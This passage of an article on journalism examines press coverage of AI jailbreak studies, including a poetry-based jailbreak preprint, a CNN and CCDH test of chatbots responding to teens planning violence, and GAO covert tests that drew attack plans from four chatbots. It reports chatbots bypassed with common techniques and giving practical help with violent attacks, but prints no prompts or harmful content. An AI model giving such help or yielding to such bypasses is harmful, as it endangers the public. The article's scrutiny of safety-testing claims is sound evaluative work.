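eWeek reported that the researchers had warned every company before publishing. According to Piercosma Bisconti, the lead researcher, only Anthropic had replied, to say that it was reviewing the findings. The article adds that Meta declined to comment and that the other companies did not respond, yet it also quotes Helen King of Google DeepMind on the company's work to update its safety filters.

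Separating the warning from the press enquiries clears up most of the confusion. Bisconti was describing who had answered his team, while Meta and Google were apparently answering reporters. Google may well have ignored the warning and then responded to the press.

Bisconti's claim still rests on his word. eWeek did not report that any company had confirmed or denied receiving a warning, or say which addresses the researchers had used. A message to a general inbox may never reach anyone who can assess it, as the automated reply Barton-Cooper received from xAI suggests. A reporter could have asked Bisconti to show the emails and asked each company whether it had received one.

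### Does the label change what readers believe?

Most research on how journalists handle preprints comes from the Covid-19 pandemic, when newsrooms suddenly began using far more of them. Alice Fleerackers and colleagues, in *Communicating Scientific Uncertainty in an Age of COVID-19* (2022), examined news stories about Covid preprints from the early months of the pandemic and found that only about half gave any sign that the research was uncertain, for example by calling it preliminary or unreviewed.

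For *Science in Motion* (2022), another team led by Fleerackers interviewed 19 health and science journalists. The journalists said they weighed the benefit to the public against the risk of spreading misinformation, and treated unreviewed work with extra scepticism. Many also felt they lacked the time or expertise to vet it properly. Because these journalists specialised in covering science, a technology or games reporter on deadline is probably even less able to vet a jailbreak preprint.

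The label "preprint" alone seems to have little effect on how credible readers find a result. *Caution, Preprint!* (2022), by the psychologists Tobias Wingen, Jana Berkessel and Simone Dohle, reports five studies in Germany and the United States. Without an explanation, non-scientists found results from preprints as credible as results from peer-reviewed articles. They rated the preprints as less credible when the researchers added a short explanation of peer review.

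This suggests that the word "preprint" alone in Nautilus would not have made many readers more cautious, but a sentence explaining it might have. However, the participants were judging research findings in a study, not skimming the news, and people who read only the headline would not see the explanation.

An article's label for an unreviewed paper is also a poor guide to how careful the article is. BGR stated most clearly that the paper was unreviewed, but still told readers that verse was "up to 18 times more effective" than prose. Nautilus labelled the paper with one unexplained word, but gave readers far more of the information they needed to judge the result.

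In the same space, a reporter could tell readers something more specific that they would understand even if they had never heard of peer review. A report on the poetry study, for example, might say, "The lab belongs to a company with a commercial interest in AI safety and has not released the poems, and nobody else has repeated the test."

### When the newsroom helps to run the test

In March 2026, CNN published a chatbot study that its investigations unit had run with the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. According to LexisNexis' *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’*, the researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in the United States and Ireland and asked ten chatbots for help with violence.

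ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the scenarios included school shootings, knife attacks, political assassinations, and bombings of political parties and synagogues. The researchers wrote clues into the prompts, such as racist remarks or terms from misogynist forums, to test whether a chatbot would detect what the user was planning.

Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. According to an aggregator's summary, Particle.news' *New Report Finds Most Major Chatbots Aided Teens in Planning Violent Attacks*, the team used 18 scenarios in November and December 2025. About 75% of responses offered practical help, and about 12% discouraged violence. Claude consistently recognised the danger and tried to steer the user away. Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time but did not reliably discourage the user.

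One strength of the design is that it gave all ten chatbots the same scenarios, so it is reasonable to compare them. Another is that it covered the kind of user parents worry about, a boy who simply asks. The test needed no jailbreak, unlike Mindgard's later test of the two chatbots that had done best.

However, "eight out of ten" is a crude summary of the results, and the percentage for each chatbot is more informative. The eight would include both a chatbot that helped in 51% of its responses and one that helped in 99%, while one that helped in 49% would look safe.

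The figures also depend on what counts as help. Suppose a boy tells a chatbot that he hates a local politician and then asks when the town hall opens. The hours are on the town hall's website, so an answer gives him nothing new, but a person who had been listening would not give it. Counting that answer as help is a fair way to test whether a chatbot recognises danger, but a poor way to measure how much more dangerous the chatbot makes him.

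The study nevertheless called chatbots a "powerful accelerant for harm". To support that, the researchers would have to compare the chatbots with a search engine, using the same boy and the same hour, but the reported figures don't include that comparison.

Particle.news reports that companies quickly made fixes after the findings. That would be a worthwhile result for any newsroom, but a company can fix the published examples without fixing the underlying problem. CNN could check whether the fixes went further by rerunning the test with new scenarios.

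Because CNN took part in the study, it could not also act as a sceptical outsider. Its partner campaigns against online harm, so neither organisation had much reason to want an unremarkable result. An easy safeguard would have been for a specialist chosen by another newsroom to score a random sample of the responses before publication.

### Four tests by the Government Accountability Office

In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, covertly tried to get attack plans out of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The GAO published the results on 18 November 2026. Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat who wants Congress to pass AI safety laws, had asked for the work.

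GAO randomly assigned two platforms to a mass-casualty scenario and two to an attack on the electrical grid, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), so it tested each platform once. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that all four platforms' safeguards reacted, but that investigators got round them with common techniques and obtained usable information from each platform in less than 12 hours. GAO checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

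The expert interviews are a clear advantage over most jailbreak studies, in which often nobody qualified checks whether the answers would work. They support the modest claim that in spring 2026 a determined and capable team could get dangerous information out of each of these four products, since that claim requires only one success per platform.

GAO's test cannot show how often such an attempt would succeed. If each platform's safeguards held in half of all attempts like this, all four would still fail together one time in 16. The test also cannot rank the platforms, because they did not face the same scenario. MeriTalk reports that GAO agreed with Anthropic on both points, and that the tests captured only one moment. The type of account matters too. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, told GAO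 it treats paid American accounts like the investigators' as lower risk than free or foreign ones.

#### How much of the plan came from the chatbot

GAO's investigators assembled the plans from the platforms' responses, outside sources and their own experience. OpenAI objected that the report did not consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from the rest, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). The objection is reasonable because a trained investigator may, without much thought, replace a bad suggestion that an amateur might miss. Some responses did contain errors, including inaccurate maps and a date that did not match the intended event.

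Anthropic also noted that GAO had not measured what the same people could have done without a chatbot. GAO acknowledged that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its work. Although nobody had timed the work without a chatbot, GAO states in the "Fast Facts" at the top of its web page that the platforms produced viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months".

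The same short summary says the prompts produced "verified, feasible attacks that would cause harm", while the longer summary beneath it says they produced feasible information that could assist someone planning an attack. The longer summary describes what GAO did better, but a reporter in a hurry will read the short one first.

OpenAI counted the results differently from GAO, which recorded one test of ChatGPT and one success. OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses to the investigators and concluded that three, less than 1%, broke its policies. Both counts can be right, because a few responses can be enough for a test to succeed, though OpenAI can fairly point out that most complied with its policies. GAO's Kevin Walsh said one company had given a similar breakdown, in which about two-thirds of the responses were refusals or redirections, but that the investigators had still got what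 they were after.

One company suspended an investigator's account only after the testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, but GAO could not tell whether that was a safety measure or a fault.

GAO withheld its prompts, as Icaro Lab had withheld its poems. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* says that Anthropic asked for more detail so that it could reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards. GAO printed the companies' letters in its report, so readers can find the main objections alongside the findings, but the poetry preprint includes no such letters.

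#### What the headlines did with it

GAO's title says that covert testing "used common platforms to create viable attack plans", which makes clear that people created the plans. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) also presents the models as tools that people used, and puts "viable" in quotation marks. *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) attributes the plans entirely to the platforms.

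The headline of Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok fail US safety tests* (2026) is the most misleading, because it suggests an official standard with a pass mark, which GAO did not set. The article relied on Hassan's news release and another newspaper's report, and repeated her statement that a terrorist could "walk away with a concrete playbook" in under 12 hours. But GAO's investigators also needed other sources to put their plans together.

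The coverage also contained small errors. FedScoop reported, in an otherwise thorough article, that both platforms in the grid scenario had suggested the same method, but the table on GAO's web page lists two different ones.

### What a reporter can check in a day

Reading the tables is the easiest check and would have prevented most of the errors in these articles. A reporter who looked at the poetry study's main table would have seen that rates ranged from 0% to 100% and that few models had rates near the average. The table of subjects would have shown that none of the 20 poems was about hate speech. If the text and a table disagree, the reporter can ask the researchers which is right, and their answer will give some idea of how carefully they work.

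The reporter should also ask to see raw answers, including failures, and should choose which ones, because a lab that picks three will pick its most alarming. If the reporter asks for, say, numbers 17, 140 and 302, the lab can't select them, and a refusal by the model among the three is also informative. The newspaper doesn't have to print anything dangerous, and a lab that can't hand over the answers can let the reporter read them on a screen.

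Someone with no stake in the result then needs to judge those answers. For a claim about weapons, that means a chemist or a biologist, since an expert on language models may not know whether the instructions would work. Someone who runs evaluations at a rival lab could help the reporter assess the method. The best question to ask them is probably "What would you want to see before believing this?" because the answer usually identifies a control the test lacked.

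Reporters can quickly ask who paid for a test, but they should also ask what the researchers' employer sells and who requested the work. DexAI's business and Hassan's plans for legislation don't make either finding wrong, but readers need a plain description of both. Calling DexAI an "ethical AI company" doesn't tell them what it sells.

A request for comment tends to produce a statement about taking safety seriously. A reporter can ask better questions, such as whether and when the company received a warning, whether it reproduced the problem and whether it has changed anything. A reporter could test King's statement that Google was updating its filters to look past "the artistic nature of content" by asking Icaro Lab to run its 20 poems through Gemini again.

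News organisations rarely follow up on their reports of unreviewed tests. The Irish Times' *Fooling AI with poetry* (2026) returned to the subject six months later and sensibly presented verse as one of many ways past a chatbot's safeguards. It quoted Bisconti saying that a prompt could be rewritten "in nearly any stylistic way you want" to get past them, but Zhou and colleagues' experiment with paraphrases and translations does not support that claim.

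The GAO story will need a follow-up too. All four companies told GAO that their products had improved since the tests. OpenAI said its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, refused the prompts that had led to the three responses that broke its policies, but OpenAI ran that check itself. Hassan has promised an early hearing on AI safety in the new Congress. A reporter could ask there whether GAO will repeat its tests on the newer models and use the same scenario for all four companies.
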